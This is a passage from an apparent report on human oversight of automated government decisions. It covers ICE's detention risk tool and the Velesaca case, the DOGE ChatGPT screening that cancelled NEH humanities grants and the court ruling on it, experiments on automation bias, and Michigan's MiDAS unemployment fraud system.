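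As early as 2015, the DHS Office of Inspector General, the watchdog for ICE's parent department, reported that the tool was time-consuming and ineffective for deciding whom to release (*U.S. Immigration and Customs Enforcement's Alternatives to Detention (Revised)*).

### How officers' objections changed the scoring

Evans and Koulish obtained the scoring method through freedom of information requests and a lawsuit, and published it in *Manipulating Risk* (2020). During the launch, ICE told supervisors they could override the tool to follow existing local policies on detention and bond. ICE later changed the points for some offences and the thresholds between risk levels to make overrides less common. As a result, the tool rated some people a moderate danger for characteristics it had previously treated as low risk.

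*The Human Factor* (Koulish and Calvo, 2019) analysed 1.4 million assessments from 2012 to 2016, when ICE used 19 versions of the tool. It found that officers and supervisors disagreed more often with low-risk ratings than with high-risk ones. Their rate of disagreement also changed while the software stayed the same. Among officers, it rose from about 4% to almost 14% as the 2016 election approached, which Koulish and Calvo link to the officers' political preferences.

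According to Koulish and Evans, ICE used the override rate to judge how well the tool worked. This gave the tool's designers a reason to make its recommendations match supervisors' usual decisions. Suppose supervisors detain 80 of every 100 low-risk people. If the tool recommends release for all 100, the override rate is 80%. If ICE switches the recommendation to detention and supervisors keep making the same decisions, the rate drops to 20%. The tool would seem to have improved, although it had become worse at identifying people who could safely be released. A low override rate can therefore also mean that the agency has adjusted the tool to match its reviewers' decisions.

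Presidents' priorities also shaped the tool. The Obama administration told ICE to concentrate on serious offenders and recent arrivals, and in February 2015 the agency removed the tool's option to recommend bond. The date of entry became the main measure of flight risk, and minor offences such as drug possession produced a medium danger rating. The tool still recommended release for people it rated low on both flight risk and danger, but fewer people could get those ratings.

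### The release option disappears

After President Trump signed two executive orders on immigration enforcement in January 2017, ICE staff reviewed the tool to bring it into line with the orders. Slides dated 1 June, which ICE (2018) released to BuzzFeed News, show counts of the possible outcomes in the tool's rules before and after the planned update.

| Recommendation | Outcomes before | Outcomes after |
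|---|---|---|
| Release | 6 | 0 |
| Supervisor to determine | 31 | 31 |
| Detain | 35 | 41 |

The slides also proposed simplifying the question about how someone had entered the country. The old version separated illegal entries before and after 1 January 2014. The new one had only two options, "lawfully entered" and "illegal/unknown entry", so someone who had crossed the border illegally twenty years earlier would get the same answer as someone who had done so a month earlier.

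ICE installed the update on 5 June. The next morning, headquarters emailed field office managers that all the tool's recommendations would now be "compliant" with the two orders, and encouraged them to forward the message to users. Headquarters did not mention in the email that the tool had stopped recommending release. The department confirmed the change in a statement the following year (Defense One, 2018).

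The orders did not tell officers to detain people whom ICE's own tool rated low risk. ICE could argue that the policy was public, since one order told the department to detain people caught breaking immigration law and to end "catch and release". But that order applied only "to the extent permitted by law", and section 236(a) and its regulations allowed release. The software update gave officers a similar signal without a written instruction, which lawyers could have challenged.

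### Half as many releases

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, treated the update as a natural experiment. He used a regression discontinuity in time, which tests for a sudden jump in outcomes when a rule changes. Gradual trends, such as a shift in whom ICE arrests, should not produce a jump on a single day. He could therefore use outcomes in cases from shortly before 5 June to estimate what would have happened in later cases under the old version.

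After the update, the tool recommended detention in more than nine out of ten cases, and the chance of release, including release on bond, fell from roughly 10% to 5%. Officers rejected the tool's recommendations only slightly more often than before, and when they did order release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

This is strong evidence that the update mattered, but it reflects the combined effect of everything that changed that day. Hausman could not separate the effect of the missing release option from that of the new flight-risk scoring. Referrals to supervisors fell by two-thirds, even though the slides show the same 31 outcomes leading to a supervisor, so the new scoring probably moved many people into categories that led to detention. The email may also have had some effect, although officers had known about the executive orders for more than four months.

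Before the update, officers rejected well over half of the tool's release recommendations but almost none of its recommendations to detain. By contrast, in one study that Hausman cites, judges setting bail in criminal cases rejected more than half of the detention recommendations. He suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence may explain the difference. Automation bias alone would not explain it, because officers who simply trusted the software would have accepted its release recommendations too.

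### New York was already detaining more people

The national study shows an effect at the time of the update, while figures from ICE's New York office show how much had changed before it. *Declaration of David Hausman* (Hausman, 2020), submitted to a court, gives the yearly totals for people the tool rated low on both danger and flight risk. The split of 2017 in the table below is calculated from those figures.

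| Period | Low-risk people | Tool recommended release | Detained without bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 (from 7 January) | 151 | 56 | 66 (44%) |
| 2014 | 331 | 234 | 116 (35%) |
| 2015 | 124 | 79 | 94 (76%) |
| 2016 | 113 | 82 | 66 (58%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 | 123 (79%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 85 (96%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 158 (97%) |
| January to September 2019 | 70 | 0 | 67 (96%) |

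In the five months before the update, the tool recommended release for 148 of these people, but only 32 low-risk people were released or offered bond, so supervisors must have rejected at least 116 of the recommendations, or 78%. The detention rate rose by 21 percentage points between 2016 and early 2017, while the tool stayed the same, and by another 16 points after the update.

Among everyone the office assessed, including people the law required it to detain, the biggest increase came even earlier. The share detained without bond rose from 60% in 2014 to 92% in 2015, the year the bond option disappeared. The timing suggests that removing the option contributed to the increase, but new enforcement priorities arrived in the same months, and yearly totals cannot separate the two effects.

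Koulish and Evans argue that the New York overrides led to the June update. They found that supervisors' disagreement over people with a low danger rating rose from about 15% in February 2017 to almost 40% in May, then fell after the update. Their explanation fits ICE's earlier practice of editing the tool to reduce overrides. But in its slides, the agency gives only the executive orders as the reason for the update. The orders could have caused both the overrides and the update, without the overrides leading to the update.

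Deference to the software doesn't easily explain the decisions after June either. In 2018 and the first nine months of 2019, the tool made no recommendation for 206 of the 233 low-risk people in New York, so a supervisor had to decide. At most eight of them were released or offered bond.

The software may still have made that choice easier. Under the old version, an officer who wanted to detain a low-risk person usually had to record a disagreement and explain it, but the new version required no explanation. Researchers could test the tool's influence further by comparing offices that used it consistently with offices that often skipped it. The wider policy would be the better explanation if releases fell equally in both groups in June 2017, whereas a fall mainly in the offices that used the tool consistently would point to the software.

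### Velesaca v Wolf

The New York Civil Liberties Union (NYCLU) obtained the New York data only after suing ICE under freedom of information law, according to NYCLU's *Jose L. Velesaca v. Decker et al*. In February 2020, the NYCLU and The Bronx Defenders, a legal aid organisation, brought a class action on behalf of people the office had detained without bond under section 236(a). They argued that individual assessment had become a formality and that the office had a secret policy of releasing almost nobody.

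"Final custody decisions are always made by ICE deportation officers", an ICE spokesman had already told journalists in VICE's *ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*. In court, the agency denied having a no-release policy and pointed out that the claimants had found no regulation, letter or memorandum containing one. It said that a supervisor considered each person after using the tool. It did not argue that a no-release policy would be lawful.

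In *Velesaca v. Wolf*, Judge Hellerstein granted a preliminary injunction on 31 March 2020 and gave full reasons in May. He held that an agency's policy need not be in writing, because a court can infer it from what the agency does. He wrote that ICE "cannot credibly dispute that which its own data strongly shows". ICE replied that the tool now referred more cases to supervisors and that supervisors departed from its recommendations more often. In his view, neither point explained why releases had fallen so sharply.

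ICE's best argument was that it was arresting riskier people. In fiscal year 2019, 2,108 of the office's 2,477 arrests (85%) involved someone with a conviction or pending criminal charges. But ICE did not claim that this share had risen sharply around 2017, and the evidence before the judge showed that arrests of people without a criminal background were increasing. The figures for low-risk people also weaken the argument. Since 2014, ICE had made a low rating harder to get, so the people who still received one should, if anything, have been safer to release.

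The agency also said that detainees could ask an immigration judge to reconsider. The judge reviews the case afresh and can order release, which would satisfy two of the conditions for repairing an earlier fault. The claimants said that about 40% of people who got a full bond hearing won release. Hellerstein found the agency's argument unconvincing because a later hearing cannot undo the weeks or months already spent in detention. He also doubted that such a hearing was an adequate remedy for a policy governing ICE's initial decisions.

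In Canada, the argument that an officer had made the decision was enough to defeat Majid Haghshenas's claim, partly because he could not connect the software to any mistake in his own case. The New York claimants did not have to show that connection, since they challenged the pattern and had seven years of the agency's records to prove it. An individual challenge would have been much harder, because the statute bars courts from reviewing ICE's discretionary decision about a particular person. Jose Velesaca, the first named claimant, also had two drink-driving convictions, and an immigration judge had already refused him bond.

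The claimants lost on one point, their request that ICE consider disabilities when making these decisions. They had no data showing that ICE ignored disabilities, and the judge ordered nothing on that claim.

The injunction barred the New York office from applying stricter release practices than it had used before 6 June 2017. The date fit the evidence about the tool but set a weak benchmark, because the office had already detained 94% of the people it assessed in 2016 and the software had lacked a bond option since 2015.

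### An order and a settlement

Restoring the old version under the injunction would have provided another test of the software's influence. A second rise in releases would have been good evidence that the tool mattered, while no rise would have made the officers or their managers the more likely cause. But ICE did not restore it. In the ACLU's *ICE Defied Court Orders, Maintained Secret No-Release Policy*, the claimants' lawyers reported an ICE official's testimony that the agency made no substantive change to its custody policies or practices to comply with the order. ICE was still using the 2017 version about eight months later.

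The parties settled in March 2022. The Bronx Defenders' *Settlement Secures Right to Consideration of Release for People Arrested by ICE* (2022) announced that ICE had agreed to abandon the no-release policy and make individual decisions. For about three years, the office would have to consider several factors before detaining someone, according to Documented's *Settlement Forces ICE to Justify Detaining Immigrants with Disabilities* (2022). Newsday lists community ties and criminal record among these factors.

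In March 2025, the claimants' lawyers returned to court. According to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *Reported* (2025), they said the office had released one person and offered bond to nobody from January 2024 to February 2025, a detention rate of 99.8%. Most of that period fell under President Biden, so the practice had outlasted the administration that removed the release option. Judge Hellerstein ruled that ICE was violating the settlement. The Bronx Defenders' *Federal Judge Orders ICE to Follow the Law* reports that he also ordered the agency to comply and extended the monitoring.

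A list of factors to consider has the same weakness as a power to override, because an official can go through every factor and still reach the same result each time. The monitoring was more useful because it produced the figures that showed the settlement had failed.

### The tool after the settlement

ICE was still using the tool in the 2023 fiscal year, the latest with detailed figures, but unevenly. HSToday's *ICE Risk Assessment Process Not Consistent Says OIG* summarises a June 2024 inspector general's report, which found that officers had not completed the assessment for 33% of the people in detention. The New York office completed it for everyone and the Houston office for 31%. But New York released almost no one the following year, so a completed assessment is poor evidence that anyone seriously considered release.

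The inspectors were worried about releases. Over two years, ICE had released about 3% of the people the tool recommended detaining, and staff had not properly justified the release in 71% of a sample of these cases. Checking such cases is reasonable, since some of the people were rated a high risk to public safety. But if a tool cannot recommend release, a decision to detain can never count as an override, so an audit of overrides will not examine any decisions to detain.

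Later changes in detention policy have narrowed the group of people for whom a risk score could affect release. In *Matter of Yajure Hurtado* (2025), the Board of Immigration Appeals, which hears appeals from immigration judges, held that people who entered the country without inspection must stay in detention and cannot ask an immigration judge for bond. Many federal judges have rejected that reading of the statute. Where the ruling applies, officers have no discretion for a risk score to inform, and the government has openly stated a policy that a court could previously infer only from data. Of the two men who brought the New York case, Velesaca had entered unlawfully, so the ruling would require his detention. Abraham Uzategui Navarro had entered on a visitor's visa and overstayed, so an officer would still have to decide whether to release him.

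## A hidden filter behind an official's signature: the US humanities grants

In April 2025 the US government cancelled more than 1,400 humanities grants. The official whose name was on the letters did not know that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons, whereas ICE's officers knew that software had produced the recommendations they saw. Associations of scholars and writers sued in *American Council of Learned Societies v National Endowment for the Humanities*, and their lawyers obtained internal emails and spreadsheets and questioned the people involved under oath. Judge Colleen McMahon used this evidence to reconstruct the process in *Opinion and Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment*, and ruled on 7 May 2026 that the cancellations were unlawful.

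### How the agency used to decide

Congress created the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH) in 1965 to support research, teaching, archives, museums and films. By statute, its chair awards the grants, normally after getting advice from a council that includes 26 private citizens. Outside experts and staff first assess each proposal, and chairs have followed the council's advice more than 90% of the time. The agency rarely ended a grant early. Adam Wolfson, who had worked there for about twenty years, could remember only a couple of cases, in which the recipients had broken the terms of their grants.

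In early 2025, President Trump ordered agencies to stop funding "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), environmental justice and "gender ideology". He also ordered agency heads to review their grants in consultation with the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body within the president's executive office. According to the American Council of Learned Societies' *Memorandum in Support of Plaintiffs’ Motion for Summary Judgment* (2026), the orders did not define DEI.

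### From a rating to a list

NEH staff first reviewed the grants awarded since January 2021, when Joe Biden became president. They rated each one high, medium, low or "N/A" (not applicable) according to how closely it seemed to involve the subjects in the orders, but these ratings did not cancel any grants.

Two DOGE employees, Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, then took over. Both were in their twenties, and neither had worked in government or grant-making before joining the administration. Before their first meeting with NEH's leaders on 12 March, Fox had searched the grant descriptions for words such as "tribal", "immigrants", "equality", "melting pot" and "gay", which he labelled "Detection Codes". He sorted the results into "Craziest Grants" and "Other Bad Grants", and later admitted that these labels were subjective. The two men also used the staff's spreadsheet, but they read only the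 short project descriptions, the grant amounts and the sums still unpaid, and did not open the applications.

Fox next looked for more grants to cancel among those the staff had rated "N/A". He gave ChatGPT each grant's description and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" The answer had to start with yes or no and give a reason in fewer than 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI, and he testified that he did not know how ChatGPT interpreted the term.

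The words "at all" set a threshold so low that almost any project about people's history or culture could meet it. ChatGPT answered yes for a study of how the plastics industry influenced building codes, and for an edition of surviving inscribed laws from ancient Rome, on the grounds that the edition "contributes to understanding Roman history and law". McMahon suspected that ChatGPT had guessed what Fox wanted and supplied it. That is possible, but ChatGPT did answer no for some projects, and the breadth of the question alone could explain many of the odd answers. Fox could have tested whether the question's breadth was the cause by adding a definition and running the same descriptions again.

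He then merged ChatGPT's answers with the staff's ratings in a spreadsheet that marked each grant "Yes" or "No" for DEI and gave a short "DEI Rationale". DOGE cancelled 1,057 grants that it had marked as DEI, then cancelled nearly all the other grants from Biden's presidency. The final lists had about 1,477 grants to cancel and about 40 to keep, including those for the papers of George Washington and Albert Einstein.

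It is doubtful that ChatGPT changed the result much, since 97% of the grants were on the list to cancel. On 12 March, Cavanaugh had already sent the acting chair, Michael McDonald, a list of 1,295 grants from Biden's presidency and suggested that the government could recover the unspent money. A "Yes" from ChatGPT excluded a grant from the list of those to keep, but a "No" gave little protection, since DOGE also cancelled about 420 grants that it had not marked as DEI. For many recipients, ChatGPT may have supplied a reason for a cancellation that would have happened anyway. McMahon did not need to settle this, because she found both grounds for cancellation unlawful.

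### One film from award to cancellation

One of the grants was for a documentary about the Colfax massacre, an attack on Black people in Louisiana in 1873. Like the others, it had passed the agency's usual expert review. Fox searched every grant description for the words on his list. ChatGPT then classified the film as DEI because it "explores a historical event that significantly impacted Black civil rights".

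Fox adopted this reason. When a lawyer later asked him why such a film was DEI, he replied, "It's focused on a singular race." McDonald testified that he did not think the grant involved DEI, but DOGE cancelled it anyway.

The standard letter to recipients mentioned neither DEI nor ChatGPT. It gave several other reasons, including that the grant no longer served the agency's priorities and that it "materially fails to comply" with its terms. DOGE had not checked whether any recipient was complying. Film-makers who wanted to contest the letter would have had to answer an accusation that nobody had investigated, without knowing the real reason for the cancellation.

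### An objection that changed nothing

On 31 March, Fox told McDonald that DOGE was "getting pressure from the top" and asked him to say if he was "no longer interested". Cavanaugh later testified that the White House had applied no such pressure, and he called the message a tactic to speed things up.

McDonald replied the next day. He wrote that there was "no justification" for cancelling a project when the stated reason made clear that it had no DEI component. But he added that "as you've made clear, it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency's email system. The process took 22 days from the first meeting to the last letters.

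| Who | What they knew | What they could change |
|---|---|---|
| NEH staff | Their own ratings. Some did not realise the cancellations were happening | Their ratings, but not the final list |
| Fox and Cavanaugh | The searches, the short descriptions and the reasons, but not what was in the applications | Every entry on the final list |
| McDonald | The list and the stated reasons, but not that ChatGPT had been involved | He could recommend sparing a grant, but DOGE could refuse |
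| The council | The government accepted that its members took no part | Nothing |
| Recipients | A standard letter with other reasons | Nothing, unless they sued |

Many of the reviewers described so far had the formal power to disagree with a filter but lacked the time or information to use it. McDonald, by contrast, noticed that some of the reasons made no sense and said so, but he could not act on his objections. He might have objected more strongly if he had known about ChatGPT, since he testified that AI was not an appropriate tool for choosing grants to cancel. He could also have refused to let DOGE use his name. Fox's message suggests that DOGE would have gone ahead anyway, but it would have had to do so more openly.

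In that email, McDonald also objected only to cancelling the grants that DOGE had wrongly classified as DEI, not the ones it had classified correctly. Even if DOGE had accepted every recommendation, a project that did promote inclusion would still have lost its money, though the edition of Roman laws might have kept its grant.

### Twenty-seven documents and the "whole record" rule

Under the Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most challenges to US federal agencies, a court reviews a decision on the "whole record". McMahon applied an earlier definition, under which the record is everything "directly or indirectly considered by agency decisionmakers". The court must also judge the decision by the reasons the agency relied on at the time, not by reasons its lawyers think of later. In *Department of Commerce v New York* (2019), a dispute about adding a citizenship question to the census,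 the Supreme Court said agencies must offer "genuine justifications for important decisions".

The government first produced 27 documents, all from NEH, as its record of the cancellations. None explained how grants were chosen for cancellation or mentioned the keyword searches or ChatGPT. In December 2025, McMahon ruled that the record was incomplete, ordered the government to complete it, and allowed the claimants to seek further evidence. The government then produced about 3,700 more documents. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete and had not made a good-faith search.

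The word "indirectly" makes the rule useful against hidden filters. An official may see only a finished list, so a record limited to what that official read could leave out the software that produced the list. In the Canadian case *Mehrara*, the judge accepted that the department's risk indicators had not affected an officer's refusal, partly because the officer did not know what they were. If McMahon had considered only what McDonald knew, the case would not have included Fox's list of words or his question to ChatGPT.

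The extra documents also affected the result. In July 2025, McMahon temporarily suspended the cancellations, mainly on free speech grounds, but found that the claimants had not shown they were likely to succeed in arguing that DOGE lacked legal authority (U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York, 2025). Ten months later, with the emails and testimony in front of her, she ruled for them on that point. The claimants added their equal protection claim only after seeing the new evidence.

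However, the agency assembles the record itself, so the rule helps only if somebody suspects that part of the record is missing. These claimants had good reason to suspect it, because NEH officials had told some recipients that DOGE had cancelled their awards. They also had national associations to pay for a long lawsuit. A benefit claimant with an ordinary refusal letter would rarely have either the grounds for suspicion or the money.

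A court also cannot order an agency to produce messages that no longer exist. Fox, Cavanaugh and McDonald had used Signal, a messaging app that can delete messages automatically. The claimants asked McMahon to penalise the government for the lost messages. She criticised the officials' practices but refused, because the claimants had won without the messages and had not proved that anyone deleted them to keep them out of the lawsuit.

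Outsiders can now check much of the process. The spreadsheets with the staff's ratings and DOGE's review have been public since March 2026, according to the American Council of Learned Societies (ACLS, 2026). Law360's *The Authors Guild et al v. National Endowment for the Humanities* reports that McMahon let the claimants repost videos of the DOGE employees' testimony.

### Who made the decision

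McMahon first held that DOGE had no legal authority to cancel the grants. Congress gave power over NEH's funding to the agency's chair, and no statute gave DOGE any. The president's orders could not give DOGE that authority either, since a president cannot grant a power that Congress has withheld. In any case, the orders gave DOGE only an advisory role, and the government had told the Supreme Court that DOGE's authority was "purely advisory".

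The government therefore needed McDonald to have made the decision, and he testified that he "was the final decider". McMahon did not believe this, and described his name on the letters as "a fig leaf". Fox had drawn up the list, and McDonald could not explain why some grants were on it and others were not. He did not know, for example, why DOGE had kept a grant for an encyclopedia of Virginia but cancelled others that also mentioned inclusiveness. In his own email, he had called it DOGE's decision.

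McMahon's reasoning goes further than *Jhuti*, where a British court looked behind an honest manager's reason for a dismissal to the hidden reason of the person who had misled her. That manager had the power to decide, but McDonald had incomplete information and, on McMahon's findings, no power to decide. DOGE concealed the use of ChatGPT from him, and his signature hid DOGE's role from the recipients. The signature still has some effect, since MTSU's *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities* (2026), an encyclopedia entry published after the ruling, says that McDonald cancelled the grants using information from subordinates.

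This part of the judgment may be open to challenge. McMahon decided the case without a trial, which a court may do only if there is no genuine dispute about the important facts. McDonald had disputed who made the decision, but she relied on case law that lets a judge disregard self-serving testimony when the documents overwhelmingly contradict it. McDonald's email is strong evidence for her view, but another court might have wanted to hear him explain it at trial.

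### Free speech and equal protection

Second, McMahon held that the cancellations violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The US government may choose its own message, but when it funds private people to express their ideas, it may not withdraw the money because it dislikes their views. McMahon found that NEH's grants support private expression. NEH even tells recipients to state that their conclusions do not necessarily represent the agency's.

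DOGE had cancelled most of the grants because it associated them with DEI, which McMahon considered a viewpoint. Many of the classifications were absurd, but this was irrelevant because the government may not punish people for their views, including views it wrongly believes they hold. She also found that cancelling grants because they dated from Biden's presidency discriminated by political association.

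The government replied that it has no duty to subsidise every kind of speech. It relied on *Rust v Sullivan* (1991), in which the Supreme Court upheld limits on speech about abortion in federally funded family-planning projects. McMahon answered that Congress itself had restricted the funding in that case, whereas it had told NEH to support work that reflects the "diversity and richness" of American culture. She accepted that a new administration may set different priorities for future grants within the law, but held that it may not take back existing grants because of their viewpoint.

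The third holding concerned equal protection, the constitutional rule against unjustified government discrimination. McMahon found that DOGE had used race, ethnicity, national origin, religion, sex and sexual orientation as criteria. Fox's list of words was direct evidence of this, and in hundreds of cases ChatGPT's only stated reason was that a project involved a particular group. Fox testified that he had done nothing to prevent ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI from discriminating by race.

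ChatGPT classified two grants for veterans' projects differently. It labelled one as DEI, which funded discussions of Chinese American veterans' experiences. The other funded discussions of war literature with veterans and other people in West Texas, and ChatGPT classified it as not DEI because the project "focuses on veterans". McMahon saw no difference in merit that could explain the different classifications. She does not say whether the Texas grant survived the wider cancellations, so the comparison is better evidence of how the filter worked than of which grants were ultimately cancelled.

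The government said that it had not classified anyone by a protected characteristic and had legitimate reasons to cancel the grants, such as rewarding merit and reducing waste. McMahon replied that DOGE had never compared the merits of any projects or read the applications. A stronger argument would have been that Fox and ChatGPT looked at the subject of each project, not the recipient's race or sex, so a white historian writing about Colfax could have lost a grant too. A higher court might therefore see the cancellations mainly as discrimination against ideas, which would make the free speech holding more important.

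### Blaming ChatGPT

The government also suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination. McMahon refused to treat ChatGPT as a separate actor, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the question and copied the answers word for word into its spreadsheets. The government could not name one grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. She compared the argument to that of a lawyer who files a brief citing cases invented by AI and then blames the AI.

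She reasoned that an AI system's classifications become the government's own once the government adopts them in an official decision. This reasoning was easy to apply to Fox, who still agreed with several of ChatGPT's answers when lawyers questioned him about them. It also prevents an agency from avoiding responsibility by claiming not to understand its own software.

The rule might not help much against a filter whose criteria look neutral. Fox's searches and ChatGPT's reasons named the protected groups openly. The Dutch student finance agency's formula did not mention origin, and its unequal effect became clear only from statistics. Under the US Constitution, a claimant must prove a discriminatory purpose as well as unequal effects. An American agency could therefore be fully responsible for such a formula and still win an equal protection case.

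### What the ruling leaves open

The judgment does not prohibit agencies from using AI to review grants or set a standard for how accurate such a tool must be. Some claimants had also argued that cancelling grants in bulk, without considering each one, was arbitrary. That claim would have been the natural place to consider whether a one-line answer to an undefined question is an adequate basis for ending a grant. McMahon did not decide the claim, because the claimants had already won on other grounds and recent Supreme Court orders had made it doubtful that her court could hear it.

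McMahon also did not decide whether a genuine review by McDonald would have been enough. If he had read the applications, considered each case afresh and been free to refuse, that would have answered much of the complaint about DOGE's authority, although she doubted that the statute let anyone cancel existing grants in bulk for ideological reasons. It would not have answered the free speech complaint if he had applied the same test, since on her reasoning a chair who personally cancels a grant because of its viewpoint also violates the First Amendment.

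The government's main procedural argument was that disputes over cancelled grants are contract claims for money, which belong in a specialised court, the Court of Federal Claims. McMahon replied that the claimants relied on the Constitution and on limits to official power, and that the specialised court cannot enforce these by ordering the government to act differently. She required the government to withdraw the letters and barred it from cancelling the grants again on similar grounds. She did not order it to pay anyone, and NEH may still end a particular grant for a lawful reason.

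The argument about contracts still matters in other cases. In August 2026, a federal appeals court blocked a mass freeze on environmental and infrastructure grants but said agencies could not be forced to pay them out (Guillén, 2026, *Appeals court blocks Trump's mass freeze on Biden-era grants*).

MTSU noted at the end of June 2026 that NEH had begun restoring the grants, and did not mention a government appeal. The scholarly associations had themselves appealed McMahon's 2025 dismissal of their claims over the closure of NEH offices and programmes. According to ACLS, the appeals court scheduled a hearing for 29 May 2026.

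## Whether reviewers catch a system's errors: the experiments

Unlike the acting chair of the US humanities endowment, most reviewers are free to reject what the software proposes, so their review is useful only if they notice when the software is wrong. Court cases rarely show how often reviewers notice, because nobody counted the errors they missed. Researchers can count missed errors in an experiment by planting the errors themselves or measuring what people choose without the software.

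### Automation bias in the laboratory

Automation bias can cause two kinds of mistake, as Green (2022) explains in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. People make commission errors when they follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. They make omission errors when they fail to act because the system raised no alert.

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured omission errors among students monitoring a simulated flight in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). When an automated aid failed to announce an event, students who had the aid responded correctly about 59% of the time, compared with about 97% for students who had only the ordinary instruments. An official who stops looking for problems in unflagged files makes the same kind of error.

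In *Disparate Interactions* (2019), Ben Green and Yiling Chen asked 554 people, recruited online, to predict whether criminal defendants would miss court or be arrested again if released before trial. Participants who saw a risk score predicted more accurately than those who did not, but less accurately than the score alone. They were also poor judges of how accurate they or the score had been. Seeing the score tended to raise their risk estimates for Black defendants and lower them for white defendants, so the human step added a further racial disparity.

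These participants were not officials. *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports three Dutch experiments about decisions on teachers' contracts, the first two with 605 and 904 members of the public and the third with 1,345 civil servants. Participants read a prediction about the teachers, from either an algorithm or a human expert, along with conflicting information. None of the groups followed the algorithm more readily than the expert.

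That result does not rule out overreliance on algorithms, because people can trust an algorithm no more than an expert and still trust both too much. In the second experiment, participants were more likely to follow advice that matched a stereotype about an ethnic minority. The civil servants did not show this pattern, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest this was because the childcare benefits scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination.

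### Choosing job candidates with a biased assistant

The largest recent experiment on racially biased recommendations comes from the University of Washington and Indiana University. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people in the United States to shortlist job candidates. In each round, a participant had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Two of the candidates were white, and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic. Earlier testers had rated these four about equally qualified. The fifth was plainly unsuitable, so the researchers could discard rounds in which participants were not paying attention.

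Participants did the first round without help. In the other three rounds, they saw recommendations that the researchers had written to imitate an AI system. One set had no racial bias, one had a moderate bias and one had a severe bias. The researchers based the moderate bias on how real language models had ranked CVs. Since participants had to pick three people, each valid shortlist had either a white or a non-white majority. The table gives the results for well-paid jobs such as construction manager.

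| Recommendations | How often they favoured white candidates | Shortlists with a white majority |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49.3% |
| Even-handed | 50% | 48.8% |
| Moderate bias for white candidates | about 74% | 75.0% |
| Severe bias for white candidates | 100% | 90.4% |
| Moderate bias against white candidates | about 26% | 25.0% |
| Severe bias against white candidates | 0% | 9.3% |

People who chose evenly between white and non-white candidates on their own reproduced a moderate bias almost exactly and resisted a severe one only a little. Without recommendations, 507 of every 1,000 shortlists would have a non-white majority. With severely biased recommendations, 96 still did, whereas none would have if participants had always accepted the advice. Participants therefore preserved about 19% of the shortlists that the bias would otherwise have changed (96 divided by 507). This catch rate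 was also 19% for the bias in the opposite direction.

Scepticism about the recommendations gave participants limited protection against bias. Those who called the recommendations poor were still about 45 percentage points less likely to choose mostly white candidates when the advice was severely biased against white candidates. Hiring experience made no detectable difference, which weakens the objection that professionals would have done much better, although presumably few of the participants were full-time recruiters.

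Some participants took a test of unconscious racial associations before choosing candidates. Wilson and colleagues report that this increased the selection of candidates who did not fit the job's stereotype by up to 13%. The effect is promising but uncertain, since none of the direct comparisons was statistically significant. It also concerned which candidates people preferred for which jobs, and the analysis did not find that the test made people less likely to follow the AI.

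The task was hard for a reviewer. The four candidates were equally good, so nothing in the CVs contradicted the advice, and each participant saw only one round with each level of bias. A recruiter who noticed across a hundred vacancies that the software always favoured white candidates might react differently. But many officials also see too few cases, or too narrow a range of them, to notice a pattern.

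### When reviewers did better

Child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did catch errors. When someone reports suspected abuse or neglect, a tool predicts how likely the child is to be removed from home within two years, and staff decide whether to investigate. For a time, a technical fault made the tool display some wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), later worked out what the scores should have been. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when its score was wrong, even when overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

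These staff had information that did not depend on the score. They knew what the caller had said and could look up the family's records, so a wrong score could contradict the rest of the file. In the hiring experiment, the only sign of a problem was the pattern of the recommendations.

When and how reviewers receive a system's advice also affects whether they catch its errors. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos asked 199 people to cut the carbohydrates in meals by changing ingredients, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice, wait for it or ask for it. They followed wrong advice less often than people who received it immediately with an explanation. But participants tended to dislike the designs that helped them most, and a busy agency might be tempted to remove such a step.

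Explanations are a less reliable remedy. Green cites studies in which explanations led people to trust wrong recommendations more, and one in which showing people how a model worked made them worse at spotting its mistakes. An official who has to read a long explanation may have less attention left for the case.

*Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) discusses a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred experiments on people working with AI. On average, the person and the AI together did worse than the better of the two alone, but they tended to do better than either alone when the person was better than the AI. *Humanwashing* infers that better models might lead to poorer outcomes. This does not follow, because a person working with an improved model can do worse than that model alone and still make fewer errors than with the old one.

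Together, the studies suggest that reviewers are most useful when they have information that the software lacks and form a view before seeing its output. An official who has only the score and the data behind it has neither advantage.

### Michigan's unemployment fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced a system called MiDAS in October 2013. It compared claimants' records with their employers' records and treated discrepancies as possible fraud. It then sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account the person no longer checked, and could record a finding of fraud if the claimant did not reply. The agency demanded the money back with penalties of up to four times the amount. Until August 2015, the software could make these findings without human involvement.

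The agency later reviewed its findings from this period. Robert Charette reported the results in *Michigan's MiDAS Unemployment System* (2018), an article in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. The last column is calculated from his figures.

| How the agency made the finding | Findings of fraud | Share that were wrong | Wrong findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software alone | 40,195 | 85% | about 34,200 |
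| Some human involvement | 22,589 | 44% | about 9,900 |

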